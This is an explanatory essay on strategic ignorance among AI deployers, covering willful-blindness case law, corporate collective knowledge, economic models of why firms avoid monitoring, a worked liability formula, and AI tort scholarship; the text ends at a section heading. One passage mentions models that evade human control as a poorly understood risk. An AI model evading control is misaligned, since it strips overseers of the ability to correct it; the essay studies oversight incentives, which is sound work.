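# Strategic Ignorance in AI Deployment: Why Firms May Avoid Knowing About Risks and How Oversight Can Change That

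## What it means for an AI deployer to avoid knowing

Strategic ignorance is the choice not to acquire available information because having it would bring duties, liability or blame. In AI, it can occur among deployers, the firms that put an AI system into use, including developers that serve their own models. Suppose a company runs a chatbot and stores its users' conversations. Its engineers propose running a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, over the stored conversations to find users who are planning violence. The company's lawyers ask whether having a list of these users would oblige the company to call the police, and what a jury would make of the list if someone on it later killed someone. The company decides not to run the classifier.

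Nobody at the company has lied or destroyed a record, and nobody there knows which users are dangerous. How to judge the company's decision not to look depends on why it made that decision and on what it means for a company to know something.

### From signal to knowledge

A risk signal is data in a system's inputs, outputs or actions that indicates possible harm and that the deployer could detect, such as a message that names a target and a date. Several things have to happen before the deployer can be said to know about it. The system logs the exchange, and the deployer keeps the log for some time. A classifier scores the exchange. A person reads what the classifier flagged and escalates it to someone with authority, who then acts on it or reports it. The company in the example stopped at the classifier, but stopping at any other step could have had much the same result, and there are subtler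 ways to stop than refusing outright.

| Step | Left out | Narrowed | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | No record of conversations | Times and lengths, without the text | Logging starts only after a complaint |
| Retain | Deletion when the session ends | Account data stays, the text goes | Records sit in an archive that takes weeks to search |
| Classify | No classifier for violence | A high threshold, one language, a small sample | One scan each quarter |
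| Review | No human reader | Reviewers see single messages without the conversation | A backlog of flags |
| Escalate | No route from reviewers to safety or legal staff | Only threats against a named victim go up | A committee that meets monthly |
| Act or report | The case closes without a decision | The firm bans the account and tells no one | The report follows the attack |

Most of these have innocent versions. Firms delete records to protect users, and reviewers fall behind because there are too many flags. But small gaps multiply, so a firm can miss most dangerous conversations even though no single decision looks like a refusal to know. Suppose a firm logs 90 percent of its conversations and scans half of those. Its monitoring coverage, the share of activity its detection systems examine, is then 45 percent. If the classifier flags 60 percent of the dangerous conversations it scans,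 and reviewers get to half of the flags, a person sees 13.5 percent of the dangerous conversations (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5).

The stage at which a firm avoids knowing about a risk also affects what investigators can find later. A flag that nobody answered stays in the firm's records, where a plaintiff can demand it, but there is no record to demand if the firm never stored the conversation.

Some signals cannot be seen in any single conversation. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points to harms that emerge over extended use, such as parasocial dependency (a one-sided emotional attachment to the chatbot) and a weakening grip on reality. A firm that carefully reviews every flagged message will still miss these harms unless it also studies whole populations of users and sets its thresholds to detect gradual drift.

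Declining to gather information is one of several ways to manage it. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to sort such practices into four types:

- **Information generation:** influencing what research the firm conducts and how. The chatbot company's refusal belongs here.
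- **Information visibility:** controlling what the firm shares, inside and outside. Flagged chats might stay with a contractor's review team and never reach the safety staff.
- **Perceived information credibility:** shaping how others interpret and trust the evidence, for instance by dismissing a classifier's flags as false alarms.
- **Information acknowledgment:** avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk, as when managers have seen the numbers and decline to call them a problem.

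In the strict sense, strategic ignorance means avoiding generating evidence of risk or keeping that evidence from people inside the firm. Discrediting evidence or refusing to acknowledge it falls outside this definition, because someone in the firm must already have the evidence to do either.

### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and willful blindness

Many legal duties to report, remove, warn or stop are knowledge-triggered, meaning they begin only when a firm learns of something. Whether such a duty applies can depend heavily on the standard of knowledge. Actual knowledge is what the firm knew, and constructive knowledge is what the law says it should have known. Willful blindness covers some of the cases in between, where courts treat someone who suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as knowing it.

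The classic American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered Jewell $100 to drive a car across the border, and the car held 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. Jewell testified that he did not know the marijuana was there. Other evidence suggested that he knew of the compartment, had good reason to think it held marijuana, and avoided making sure so that he could deny responsibility if caught. The court upheld his conviction. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable, and that people ordinarily "know" things of which they are less than certain. It also argued that if deliberate ignorance were a defence, drug traffickers "would make the most of it". This argument about incentives applies easily to companies.

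Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote for the four dissenting judges. He objected that the jury never had to find that Jewell was aware of a high probability that the car held drugs, and that nobody told it to acquit if he actually believed the car held none. A child who carries a gift-wrapped package home from Mexico without looking inside has also chosen not to learn what it contains. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now contains both safeguards, and it rules out a finding of knowledge against someone who was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". Kennedy showed the same caution when the defendant was a company. In an opinion printed in the Environmental Law Reporter (1985), he reversed the convictions of a scrap-metal business, Pacific Hide & Fur Depot, and a co-defendant under a toxic-substances law because the trial judge should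 not have instructed the jury on willful blindness at all.

The most awkward limit for AI deployers comes from the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990). Janis, a landlord, had rented out a house where a gambling ring took bets by telephone. He commuted every day along a road close to the house, and prosecutors argued that he could easily have driven past to see what was going on. Judge Richard Posner replied that a lack of curiosity is not avoidance. Janis would have been avoiding knowledge if the house had stood on his usual route and he had changed that route for fear of what he would see. Posner accepted that avoidance can be purely mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will", but he found no evidence of that either, and Janis got a new trial.

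In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that defendants are willfully blind only if they personally believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This is a stricter standard than recklessness, which requires only knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, or negligence, which applies when a person should have known of the risk but did not. The Court also rejected the lower court's standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk, as too weak. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, lost even under the stricter test. It had bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB, copied everything but its cosmetic features, and hired a lawyer to check for American patents without telling him that the product was a copy. He missed SEB's patent, and the justices could see no reason for not telling him except plausible deniability. A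 deployer that commissions an outside safety audit and withholds its incident logs from the auditors would be in much the same position.

The chatbot company is a harder case on both parts of the test. It has millions of users, so its staff surely believe that at least one of them is planning violence, but they don't believe this about any particular user, and a duty to report can apply only to a particular user. General awareness is enough for some purposes. As the Court noted in *Global-Tech*, the file-sharing services Grokster and StreamCast were fully aware that people routinely used their software to infringe copyright, so it had not needed willful blindness to hold them liable. On the question of deliberate action, a company that never thought of building a classifier resembles the landlord who did not drive past, while one that built a classifier and then switched it off resembles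 the landlord who changes his route. A company that considered a proposal for a classifier, discussed the legal implications and refused to build it falls somewhere between the two, perhaps close to Posner's effort of will, and a prosecutor could not count on winning.

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) would make willful blindness easier for prosecutors to prove. The paper scores how readily a firm's systems could establish a given fact. When the score approaches 1, the firm could easily find the answer, so choosing not to look becomes the deliberate act that the doctrine requires. If a firm orders its staff not to run an available check and later turns out to have processed transactions for sanctioned parties, the unused check is arguably evidence of willful blindness. That reading would probably cover the chatbot company, whose engineers were ready to run the scan, but it would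 not cover a firm that took care never to build the tool. The paper offers a theory of how courts might reason, and current law leaves firms more room to avoid knowing. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a registry for AI agents, predicts that without legal duties to inquire, many people will choose "comfortable ignorance".

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company has no mind of its own, so under the ordinary rule, *respondeat superior*, courts attribute to it what any one employee knew and intended while acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The rule works badly when the knowledge is split among employees. In an AI firm, a reviewer may know that someone using an anonymous account described an attack, while someone in billing knows the account holder's name.

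In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit treated a bank as knowing the sum of what its employees knew. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The bank argued that this criminalised poor internal communication. The appeals court upheld the conviction and called the instruction necessary because large corporations divide knowledge into compartments.

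Other courts have been more cautious. In a case against the government contractor SAIC, the D.C. Circuit (2010) refused to let a jury pool employees' knowledge under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, because pooling could turn an honest failure to communicate into fraud. But a plaintiff who proves that a contractor's structure kept it from learning the truth may still establish deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, both of which the Act treats as knowledge.

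Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) conclude in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that collective knowledge has a limited role, if any, in crimes that require intent. They read the *Bank of New England* decision as resting ultimately on one head teller's willful conduct. This slightly oversimplifies the decision, because the court also thought that the staff's failure to inquire could amount to flagrant indifference. They also report that senior Justice Department officials said in December 2025 that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they can also charge an individual. Nyquist and colleagues, who defend companies professionally, still advise clients to avoid any appearance of exploiting information silos, because prosecutors may treat that as intentional.

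Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, thinks that willful blindness fits companies badly. Employees of a siloed company do have the knowledge, and it is odd to accuse the company of both knowing something and avoiding knowing it. Elliott would ask whether the company's internal controls capture the information that the law requires. Every control system discards information, as a thermostat reduces all temperatures to too hot or too cold, and a firm is at fault when its system discards what the law obliges it to notice. For a deployer, this would mean examining the classifier's categories and the review queue, without having to prove a state of mind. The test does need a rule that specifies what the firm must notice. Elliott concedes that it is harder to apply to general offences such as fraud, where courts might have to compare the firm with the best practice of its industry.

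A classifier, unlike a bank teller, is not an employee. If it flags a conversation that no employee ever opens, a doctrine that adds up employees' knowledge would not count the flag. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer cannot claim ignorance of risks explicitly identified in its system's logs, just as a drug company cannot call a side effect unforeseeable when it was predictable from the company's own clinical data. The paper would also treat developers as knowing the risks reflected in their training data, which for a large language model comes close to treating them as knowing everything. The claim about logs is much better, but a firm that must answer for every entry has a reason to log less.

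### Why the firm did not look

These doctrines focus mostly on what a defendant believed and did, and less on motive, although Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, suggested that the blame for willful blindness may depend on a person's reasons for remaining blind. Those reasons matter a good deal for AI companies, because a firm that does not look for risks may simply be short of money or keeping a promise of privacy to its users.

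A firm that does not look for a risk is strategically ignorant if it would turn down a free scan, but would accept one if knowing the result had no legal or reputational consequences. Such a firm stands to lose more from knowing than the information is worth to it. If the firm would accept a free scan despite the consequences, it had avoided looking to save money. If it would decline even a free scan with no consequences, it has some other reason, such as privacy.

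A firm that cannot detect a harm, however much it spends, has not chosen to be ignorant of it. But a firm can also make itself unable to detect harms, by deleting records or designing a product whose contents it cannot read. The test then applies to that earlier choice.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done in other circumstances, and real motives are mixed, so in practice the test depends on indirect evidence. A company that already scans the same conversations for payment fraud can hardly claim that scanning them is too expensive or too intrusive. Files full of advice on the consequences of knowing, with no estimate of what the scan would cost, also suggest that the company is avoiding knowledge. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* proposes that outsiders with no commercial tie to the developer test claims about cost by examining its monitoring systems and cost models,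 with authority to publish what they find. On the paper's account, a developer that says monitoring is infeasible but never submits that claim to such a review has not met the standard of reasonableness.

Declining to look also differs from looking and then doing nothing. The *Bank of New England* case involved some of each. A former teller testified that a head teller knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because he was "a good customer". Staff also guessed that he was a bookmaker and suspected him of arranging his withdrawals to escape the reports, yet failed to ask whether the bank had to report them. A penalty for failing to report targets people who know and keep quiet. Where liability requires knowledge, that penalty does not reach people who never ask, and raising it gives them another reason not to ask. To reach them, the law has to require the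 inquiry or treat the failure to inquire as knowledge. An AI company that flags a user, discusses the case and tells no one is in the head teller's position. If a company never ran its classifier, a harsher duty to report what it finds would only strengthen its lawyers' advice not to look.

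## Economic models of when a firm gains by not looking

The lawyers who advised the chatbot company were weighing two effects of looking for dangerous users. Looking prevents some harm that the company might otherwise have to pay for, but it also leaves evidence about the harm that happens anyway. Economists and legal scholars have modelled such choices since the 1980s. Their models all show that a firm can gain by staying ignorant, but they differ on when, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about whether victims and prosecutors could trace a harm to the firm without the firm's own information.

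### If the firm pays for every harm

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the case most favourable to liability in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If it pays for all of that harm, information that lets it prevent $1 million of harm saves it $1 million, so it will buy information whenever the benefit to society exceeds the cost. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took too little care, and its incentive to investigate depends largely on what the court expects it to have known. If the court judges precautions only against the risks the firm knew about, the firm has a reason not to learn of more. That reason disappears if the court also asks whether the firm should have investigated.

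Few firms pay for every harm, though. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that chemical manufacturers often do not. A person who sues the maker of a chemical has to prove that the chemical can cause the disease in question, which may take years of research that the manufacturer is in the best position to do. A manufacturer that tests its product and finds a hazard has therefore paid for evidence that victims can use against it, and that they would have struggled to get otherwise. Wagner proposed shifting the burden of proof, so that a manufacturer that had skipped basic testing would have to show that its product did not cause the harm. Victims of AI may have a similar problem getting evidence. If a stranger plans a killing with a chatbot, for example, the victim's family cannot know about the chatbot's role unless somebody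 finds the conversation.

### When monitoring produces evidence

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analyses strict liability for employee crimes that are hard for outsiders to detect and that the firm is better placed than the government to catch. The firm is liable for any crime that comes to light, and the fine does not depend on how likely detection was. As Kraakman (1998) summarises the result in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, monitoring lowers the firm's expected costs by preventing misconduct, but raises them by making the firm more likely to be held liable for the misconduct that still occurs. The firm may therefore monitor too little, or not at all.

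Arlen and Kraakman (1997) give the fullest version of the argument in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. In their model, employees have too little money to pay for the harm they do, so fining them cannot deter every offence. The firm does not know in advance which employees will be tempted. Everyone is risk neutral, meaning that they care only about average gains and losses, and the government's detection efforts stay fixed. Monitoring saves the firm money by preventing some offences, which Arlen and Kraakman call the deterrent effect, but it also raises the risk of punishment for the remaining offences, which they call the liability enhancement effect.

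In their numerical example, five employees commit an offence if the firm does not monitor, and the government detects each offence with a probability of 1/5. With monitoring, only three do, but the probability of detection is 1/2. If the fine for each detected offence is F, a firm that does not monitor expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F. A firm that monitors expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring. Not monitoring is therefore cheaper for the firm whatever the fine, and a larger fine widens the gap. Because monitoring prevents 40 percent of the offences, it would increase the firm's expected fines only if it raised the probability of detection above 1/3.

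The model applies even if the firm does not report itself, because employees may talk and a government that already suspects something can subpoena the firm's files. Arlen and Kraakman mention the securities firm Princeton Newport, where the authorities identified a suspect employee from trading records and later used the firm's own documents and tapes of its traders' phone calls.

Even when monitoring lowers a firm's expected fines, the firm can gain less from it than society does. Suppose that monitoring cuts the number of offences from five to two and raises the probability of detecting each one from 1/5 to 1/3. If the fine per offence is F, the firm's expected fines fall from F to two thirds of F. Now suppose the fine is three times the harm from an offence, so that a firm that monitors pays on average exactly for the harm its employees do. Monitoring then saves the firm an amount equal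 to the harm from one offence, while society avoids the harm from three. A fine of nine times the harm would make the firm's saving equal to society's, but the firm would then pay, on average, three times the harm from each remaining offence. It would spend too much on other precautions and produce too little.

A firm may also be tempted to bluff. If employees believe that it monitors them, only three will offend, whether or not it does. The firm can then expect to pay 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring if it monitors, but only 3 × 1/5 × F, or 0.6F, if it does not. Employees who understand this will not believe the threat. A chatbot company that tells users it reviews their conversations for safety faces the same temptation, because the announcement may deter some of them at almost no cost, while reviewing the conversations creates records.

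The liability enhancement effect arises only from what Arlen and Kraakman call policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, which make punishment more likely. Strict liability works much better for preventive measures, such as locking a drug warehouse, which stop misconduct without producing evidence of it. By this reasoning, strict liability gives an AI company good reason to train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but much less reason to record who made them or check how often the refusals fail.

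Switching to a negligence rule does not automatically help. Kraakman describes a 1995 model by Cyrus Chu and Yingyi Qian in which a firm is liable only if a court finds its employee negligent. The firm's monitoring records are often the best evidence of negligence, so the firm has a strong incentive to withhold them.

These models are about employees, while the chatbot company is worried about its users. The argument depends on how much harm looking prevents, compared with how much easier looking makes it to prove the company's part in the harm that still occurs. Users' choices need not matter much, because the company can also prevent harm by closing an account or calling the police.

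### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Evidence can harm a firm even if no court ever sees it, because customers may react to it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that each sell a different product and do not know how harmful it is. Each firm can pay to test its product, at a cost that varies from firm to firm, and can prove the result to consumers. Consumers know how harmful such products are on average, but cannot see whether a particular firm has run the test.

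If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good test results and withhold bad ones. Consumers are suspicious of silent firms, but only somewhat, because some of them have no results to publish. Mandatory disclosure makes testing less valuable to a firm because it can no longer withhold a bad result.

Suppose that a product earns $9 million if consumers know it is safe, $1 million if they know it is dangerous, and $4 million if they know that nobody has tested it. Good and bad test results are equally likely. If the firm must publish its result, testing brings in $5 million on average before paying for the test, which is $1 million more than not testing. If the firm may instead stay silent, consumers suspect that it is hiding a bad result, and a silent firm earns only $2.25 million. Testing then brings in about $5.6 million on average, or about $3.4 million more than not testing. A firm whose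 test costs $2 million will therefore run it only if the law allows it to hide a bad result.

In 1985, Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied sellers who can test their products for free. If disclosure is voluntary, consumers assume that every seller has tested and take silence as a sign of a bad result. Sellers with good results disclose them to avoid that suspicion, then sellers with middling results do the same, until almost all results are public. If disclosure is mandatory, a seller that has tested must report the result, so consumers can believe that a silent seller hasn't tested. A seller may therefore choose not to test, even though testing is free.

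Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads them to gather more, some of it good news that they share with consumers. Shavell's earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), favored mandatory disclosure for sellers because a right to stay silent leads people to spend more on information than it is worth to society. In all of these models, however, a duty to disclose, by itself, reduces testing.

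Polinsky and Shavell also consider liability. Under negligence, their results hardly change, because firms take the required care and so do not pay. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference, since consumers who expect full compensation have no reason to care how risky the product is. Strict liability causes the problem in Arlen's model because Arlen assumes that the firm often avoids paying for the harm, while Polinsky and Shavell assume that it always pays. Arlen's assumption fits an AI company better wherever the main evidence of what happened is on the company's own servers.

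Polinsky and Shavell add that if the government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should also require disclosure. Real testing rules fall well short of perfect regulation. American manufacturers must test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and must test a mattress's resistance to fire but not whether its smoke is poisonous. A law that made AI companies publish the results of any safety tests they ran, without requiring particular tests, would be even weaker.

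### Penalties that favour the firm that looks

The most direct remedy is to make the firm's liability depend on whether it monitored. Arlen and Kraakman return to the firm with five potential offenders and set the fine at twice the cost of monitoring. If the firm does not monitor, it expects to pay one fine. If it does, it pays only the cost of monitoring, because it owes no fine for the three offences that still occur. The firm therefore monitors, and its employees can believe that it will.

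The weakness of this rule is that a firm that monitors properly does not pay for the harm that remains, so a business that does a lot of damage even with proper monitoring will grow larger than it should. The court also has to know how much monitoring is enough. Arlen and Kraakman think even a poorly specified duty is better at getting firms to monitor than strict liability, which may produce no monitoring at all.

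Another approach is to keep strict liability but stop anyone from using the firm's findings against it. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had passed some form of environmental audit privilege, which kept a company's reports on its own pollution out of court, generally if the company promptly reported and fixed what it found. A privilege removes much of the liability enhancement effect, but Arlen and Kraakman reject it in most cases, chiefly because it also protects the individuals who broke the law. The government also has to spend money rediscovering what the company already knows. Because it will then catch fewer offences, it has to punish the ones it catches much more severely, perhaps beyond what the company can pay.

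Arlen and Kraakman prefer composite liability, which combines high penalties for firms in general with reduced penalties for those that monitor, report and cooperate. In its simplest form, it has two penalties, each equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. Detection is less likely when a firm does not monitor, so in the example a firm that did not monitor pays five times the harm, while one that did everything required of it pays twice the harm. On average, each firm then pays for exactly the harm its employees cause, and monitoring is worth as much to the firm as it is to society.

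The reduced penalty must also give a firm a reason to report an offence it has discovered. By then it is too late to deter that offence, and reporting it replaces a possible penalty with a certain one. The firm will report only if the reduced penalty is smaller than the full penalty multiplied by the chance that the government would find out anyway. Arlen and Kraakman use this condition to criticise the United States Sentencing Guidelines for organisations, the best-known composite regime. For a large company, the discount for reporting, cooperating and accepting responsibility could be as little as half the fine. Such a company has no reason to report an offence if the chance that the government would discover it is below 50 percent.

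Composite liability also has critics. According to Kraakman, Daniel Fischel and Alan Sykes oppose adding any negligence standard to strict liability because judges will misapply it and firms will end up paying for more than the harm. Kraakman replies that lawmakers can lower the reduced penalty to compensate. Oded (2010), in *Inducing Corporate Compliance*, raises the more serious difficulty that courts struggle to tell real monitoring from monitoring done for show. A firm could buy a cheap compliance programme, receive the reduced penalty and carry on as before. An AI company could do this by setting a classifier to flag almost nothing.

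Oded would ignore the quality of monitoring and look only at whether the firm reported itself. Every firm would pay for the harm it caused, and a firm that had not reported itself would also pay what the authorities spent on the case. This rule would be much easier to administer. But if an investigation costs little compared with the harm, as it may, the discount for reporting is also small, and the scheme would depend mainly on how much the authorities raise the penalty for harms that usually go undetected.

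Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, disputes the premise that companies face penalties harsh enough to discourage monitoring. Even record fines seldom affect a company's share price, companies rarely report their own misconduct despite legal rewards for doing so, and prosecutors and courts treat failed compliance plans generously. Coffee would reserve leniency for objective conduct that helps deter crime. The evidence on fines is a good reason not to attribute every failure to monitor to severe penalties. The rarity of self-reporting, however, is what Arlen and Kraakman's condition predicts when discounts are modest and detection is unlikely.

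### A worked example

A simple formula brings these effects together. A company looks for dangerous uses of its system only if looking is cheaper than not looking:

m + p(1 − e)q₁(D + K) < p·q₀(D + F)

The left side is the cost of looking, and the right side is the cost of not looking. The amounts below are invented and cover one year.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Cost of monitoring | $0.1 million |
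| p | Chance of a harmful case if the company does not look | 2% |
| e | Share of harmful cases that looking prevents | 50% |
| q₀ | Chance that someone traces the harm to the company without its records | 20% |
| q₁ | The same chance with its records | 80% |
| D | Compensation, equal to the harm | $100 million |
| K | Extra penalty for having known | $100 million |
| F | Extra penalty for not having looked | $0 |

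The company would pay $1.7 million if it looks, made up of $0.1 million for monitoring and $1.6 million in expected liability, and $0.4 million if it doesn't. Looking would therefore leave the company $1.3 million worse off, even though it would spare society $1 million of expected harm for $0.1 million of monitoring.

The company expects to pay $0.4 million if it does not look. If it looks, preventing half the cases would reduce this to $0.2 million, but the records make the remaining cases four times as likely to be traced, which raises it to $0.8 million. The penalty for having known doubles that to $1.6 million, and monitoring adds $0.1 million, for a total of $1.7 million.

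This company is strategically ignorant by the free-scan test. Even if monitoring were free, looking would cost it $1.6 million, which is more than not looking would cost, so it would refuse the scan. If the results had no legal consequences, with no penalty for knowing and no higher chance of being caught, looking would cost $0.3 million including the monitoring, and the company would do it.

The table shows how the company would respond to different rules.

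| Rule | Cost of looking | Cost of not looking | Does it look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.7m | $0.4m | No |
| Compensation doubled to $200m | $2.5m | $0.8m | No |
| No penalty for having known | $0.9m | $0.4m | No |
| No penalty for having known, $150m for not having looked | $0.9m | $1.0m | Yes |
| $100m for having known, $350m for not having looked | $1.7m | $1.8m | Yes |
| 80% chance of tracing the harm either way | $1.7m | $1.6m | No |
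| 80% chance either way, no penalty for having known | $0.9m | $1.6m | Yes |

Doubling the compensation makes matters worse, as in Arlen's model. Abolishing the penalty for having known removes more than half of the gap, but the decision stays the same because the company's records still make it much easier to sue. To change the decision, the law must penalise not looking by more than $125 million if it has dropped the penalty for having known, and by more than $325 million if it has not. These sums are large because the company would pay only if a harmful case occurred and someone traced it, which has a 0.4 percent chance of happening each year.

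Making harm easier to trace without the company's cooperation also helps. A legal duty to keep logs might do this, since investigators could find the conversation whether or not the company had examined it. But even if the chance of tracing is 80 percent whether or not the company looks, looking still costs slightly more than not looking until the penalty for having known is also removed.

Even with a better detector, the company would start looking only if doing so prevented more than 81 percent of harmful cases, assuming no penalty for having known or for not having looked. The $100 million penalty for knowing raises that threshold to about 91 percent, because a company that expects to miss some dangerous users has to consider lawsuits over those it missed.

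An audit privilege would get the company to look. If nobody could use the company's records, the chance of tracing harm would stay at 20 percent, nobody could prove that the company had known, and looking would cost it $0.3 million. But the company would expect to pay only $0.2 million towards the $1 million of harm that remained, and victims would bear the rest. To make the company bear the full cost, the law would have to charge it $500 million for each case that came to light.

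Under Arlen and Kraakman's composite rule, a company would owe $125 million in each traced case if it had looked (the harm divided by 80 percent) and $500 million if it had not (the harm divided by 20 percent). Its expected cost would be $1.1 million if it looked and $2 million if it did not. The $0.9 million difference equals society's gain from looking, which is the $1 million of prevented harm less the cost of monitoring. If the company had found a case and keeping quiet carried only a 20 percent chance of discovery, it would prefer to report only if the full penalty exceeded $625 million.

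### Reputation, commerce, managers and insolvency

The formula leaves out several things that could change the firm's decision, including publicity, which can hurt the firm whether it looks or not. Bad publicity works like a higher penalty for knowing if the public is angrier with a firm that knew of the danger, and like a penalty for not looking if the public blames a firm for failing to check. Arlen and Kraakman observe that markets tend to behave like a strict liability rule, punishing a firm when harm comes to light regardless of how it was discovered. A firm's concern for its reputation is therefore not a reliable incentive to monitor.

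Studying conversations can also earn the company money. At the starting values, the company would look despite the legal risk if this earned it more than $1.3 million, for example by improving its product. But the gain may come from keeping and analysing conversations in general, which a company can do without searching them for signs of violence.

The formula treats the company as one person, but managers make the decision. According to Arlen and Kraakman, managers of publicly held firms bear much of the cost of monitoring and do not directly bear the firm's liability. Shareholders may not correct them because, as Coffee points out, the largest investors own thousands of companies and gain little from watching any one of them. Coffee argues for penalties on senior managers as a group, whom he considers the least deterred and the best able to change what the firm does. A manager who expects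 to leave before any lawsuit would discount both sides of the formula and give most weight to the cost of monitoring.

Penalties also deter less when companies doubt they will be imposed. In *Countering Capture*, Arlen (2022) argues that large companies use their influence over Congress and the White House to weaken enforcement, and that civil agencies are more exposed to this pressure than criminal prosecutors. If a company sees only a 50% chance of being penalized for not looking, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same effect as a certain one.

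The penalty for not having looked cannot exceed what a company is able to pay. In the example, that penalty would never lead a company with less than $225 million to look, even if the law had abolished the penalty for knowing. This problem is common. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7 percent of organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm.

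For such companies, Arlen and Kraakman suggest that the government inspect monitoring programmes periodically and fine inadequate ones before any harm occurs. Suppose a regulator inspected one company in ten each year. A fine of just over $5 million would make the company in the example look if there were no penalty for having known. With the $100 million penalty in place, the fine would have to exceed $13 million. Both fines are far smaller than the penalties a court would need to threaten after a disaster, because an inspector can find a missing monitoring programme in any year, while a court hears of it only in the rare year when somebody gets hurt and can prove why.

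## Legal arguments about whether AI liability discourages looking

Legal scholars have begun to apply this economic reasoning to AI companies. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that negligence is the best basis for injured people to sue the developers of general-purpose AI models for compensation. Yet he concludes that liability of any kind will tend to discourage developers from investigating the harms they may cause.

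### How a record of risk helps plaintiffs

AI companies face the problem that Wagner described for chemical manufacturers, because a test that finds a danger helps plaintiffs prove what caused the harm. The result also shows that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Courts can add these to compensation when a defendant consciously disregarded a known and substantial risk. Ramakrishnan argues that a company with a worrying result also has reason not to weigh it carefully, disclose it or investigate further.

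Ramakrishnan thinks these incentives may be stronger in AI than in other industries. American regulators can make carmakers and chemical companies test their products and report hazards, he argues, but AI developers have no comparable regulator. This slightly overstates the contrast because, as his article notes, California and New York now require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols. He also worries that so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Some of the worst risks, such as models that evade human control, are poorly understood, and society relies on the developers to discover them.

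Ramakrishnan bases his argument on legal doctrine and the history of other industries, rather than on evidence that an AI company skipped a test for fear of lawsuits. He accepts that AI companies don't act entirely out of narrow self-interest, but sees no reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

### When correcting a model counts against its developer

An early version of this worry was about fixing models. Developers often improve a model through human feedback, in which people write or rate sample answers and the developer trains the model on the results. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) argued that American law may discourage this in two ways.

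The first involves Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people create. A system that only quotes web pages resembles a search engine and would probably be immune, even if it quoted a page that encourages suicide. If the company hires contractors to teach the system to write better answers, those answers become more like the company's own speech, and it may lose its immunity. Companies that "put their head in the sand" may therefore be better protected than those that intervene.

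Some liability depends on the defendant's state of mind. A public figure who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Retraining a model to stop it repeating a falsehood makes the falsehood rarer, but also suggests that the company knew about it. Developers might avoid this kind of liability by "not inquiring into what their model says or why".

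Henderson and colleagues thought that courts could weaken this effect. Correcting a model may count as reasonable care, which protects a company against a negligence claim. Courts could also apply willful blindness more broadly, or decide that it is enough for a company to know in general that its model produces falsehoods. Every developer already knows that, so refusing to learn more would gain them little. But courts have generally asked whether a defendant knew of a particular false statement, which raises the same difficulty as the chatbot company's general belief that some user is dangerous. A company that refused to check after a victim complained would be in a much weaker position.

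Henderson and colleagues propose removing the state-of-mind requirement for defamation by AI and asking instead whether the developer followed standard practices for reducing false speech. Developers would then gain no legal advantage from not knowing about false statements, and correcting them would not add legal risk.

Their point about immunity matters less for chatbots that write their own answers, which Henderson and colleagues thought unlikely to be immune. The problem of state of mind remains serious for defamation and for claims that a company helped a user commit a crime, but it may matter less when a chatbot's words contribute to a death. Henderson and colleagues expected courts to demand more than negligence in such cases. But Ramakrishnan reports that in 2025 a federal trial court in Florida treated Character Technologies' chatbots as products, which allows plaintiffs to use the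 rules on defective products.

### Whether documented care protects a company

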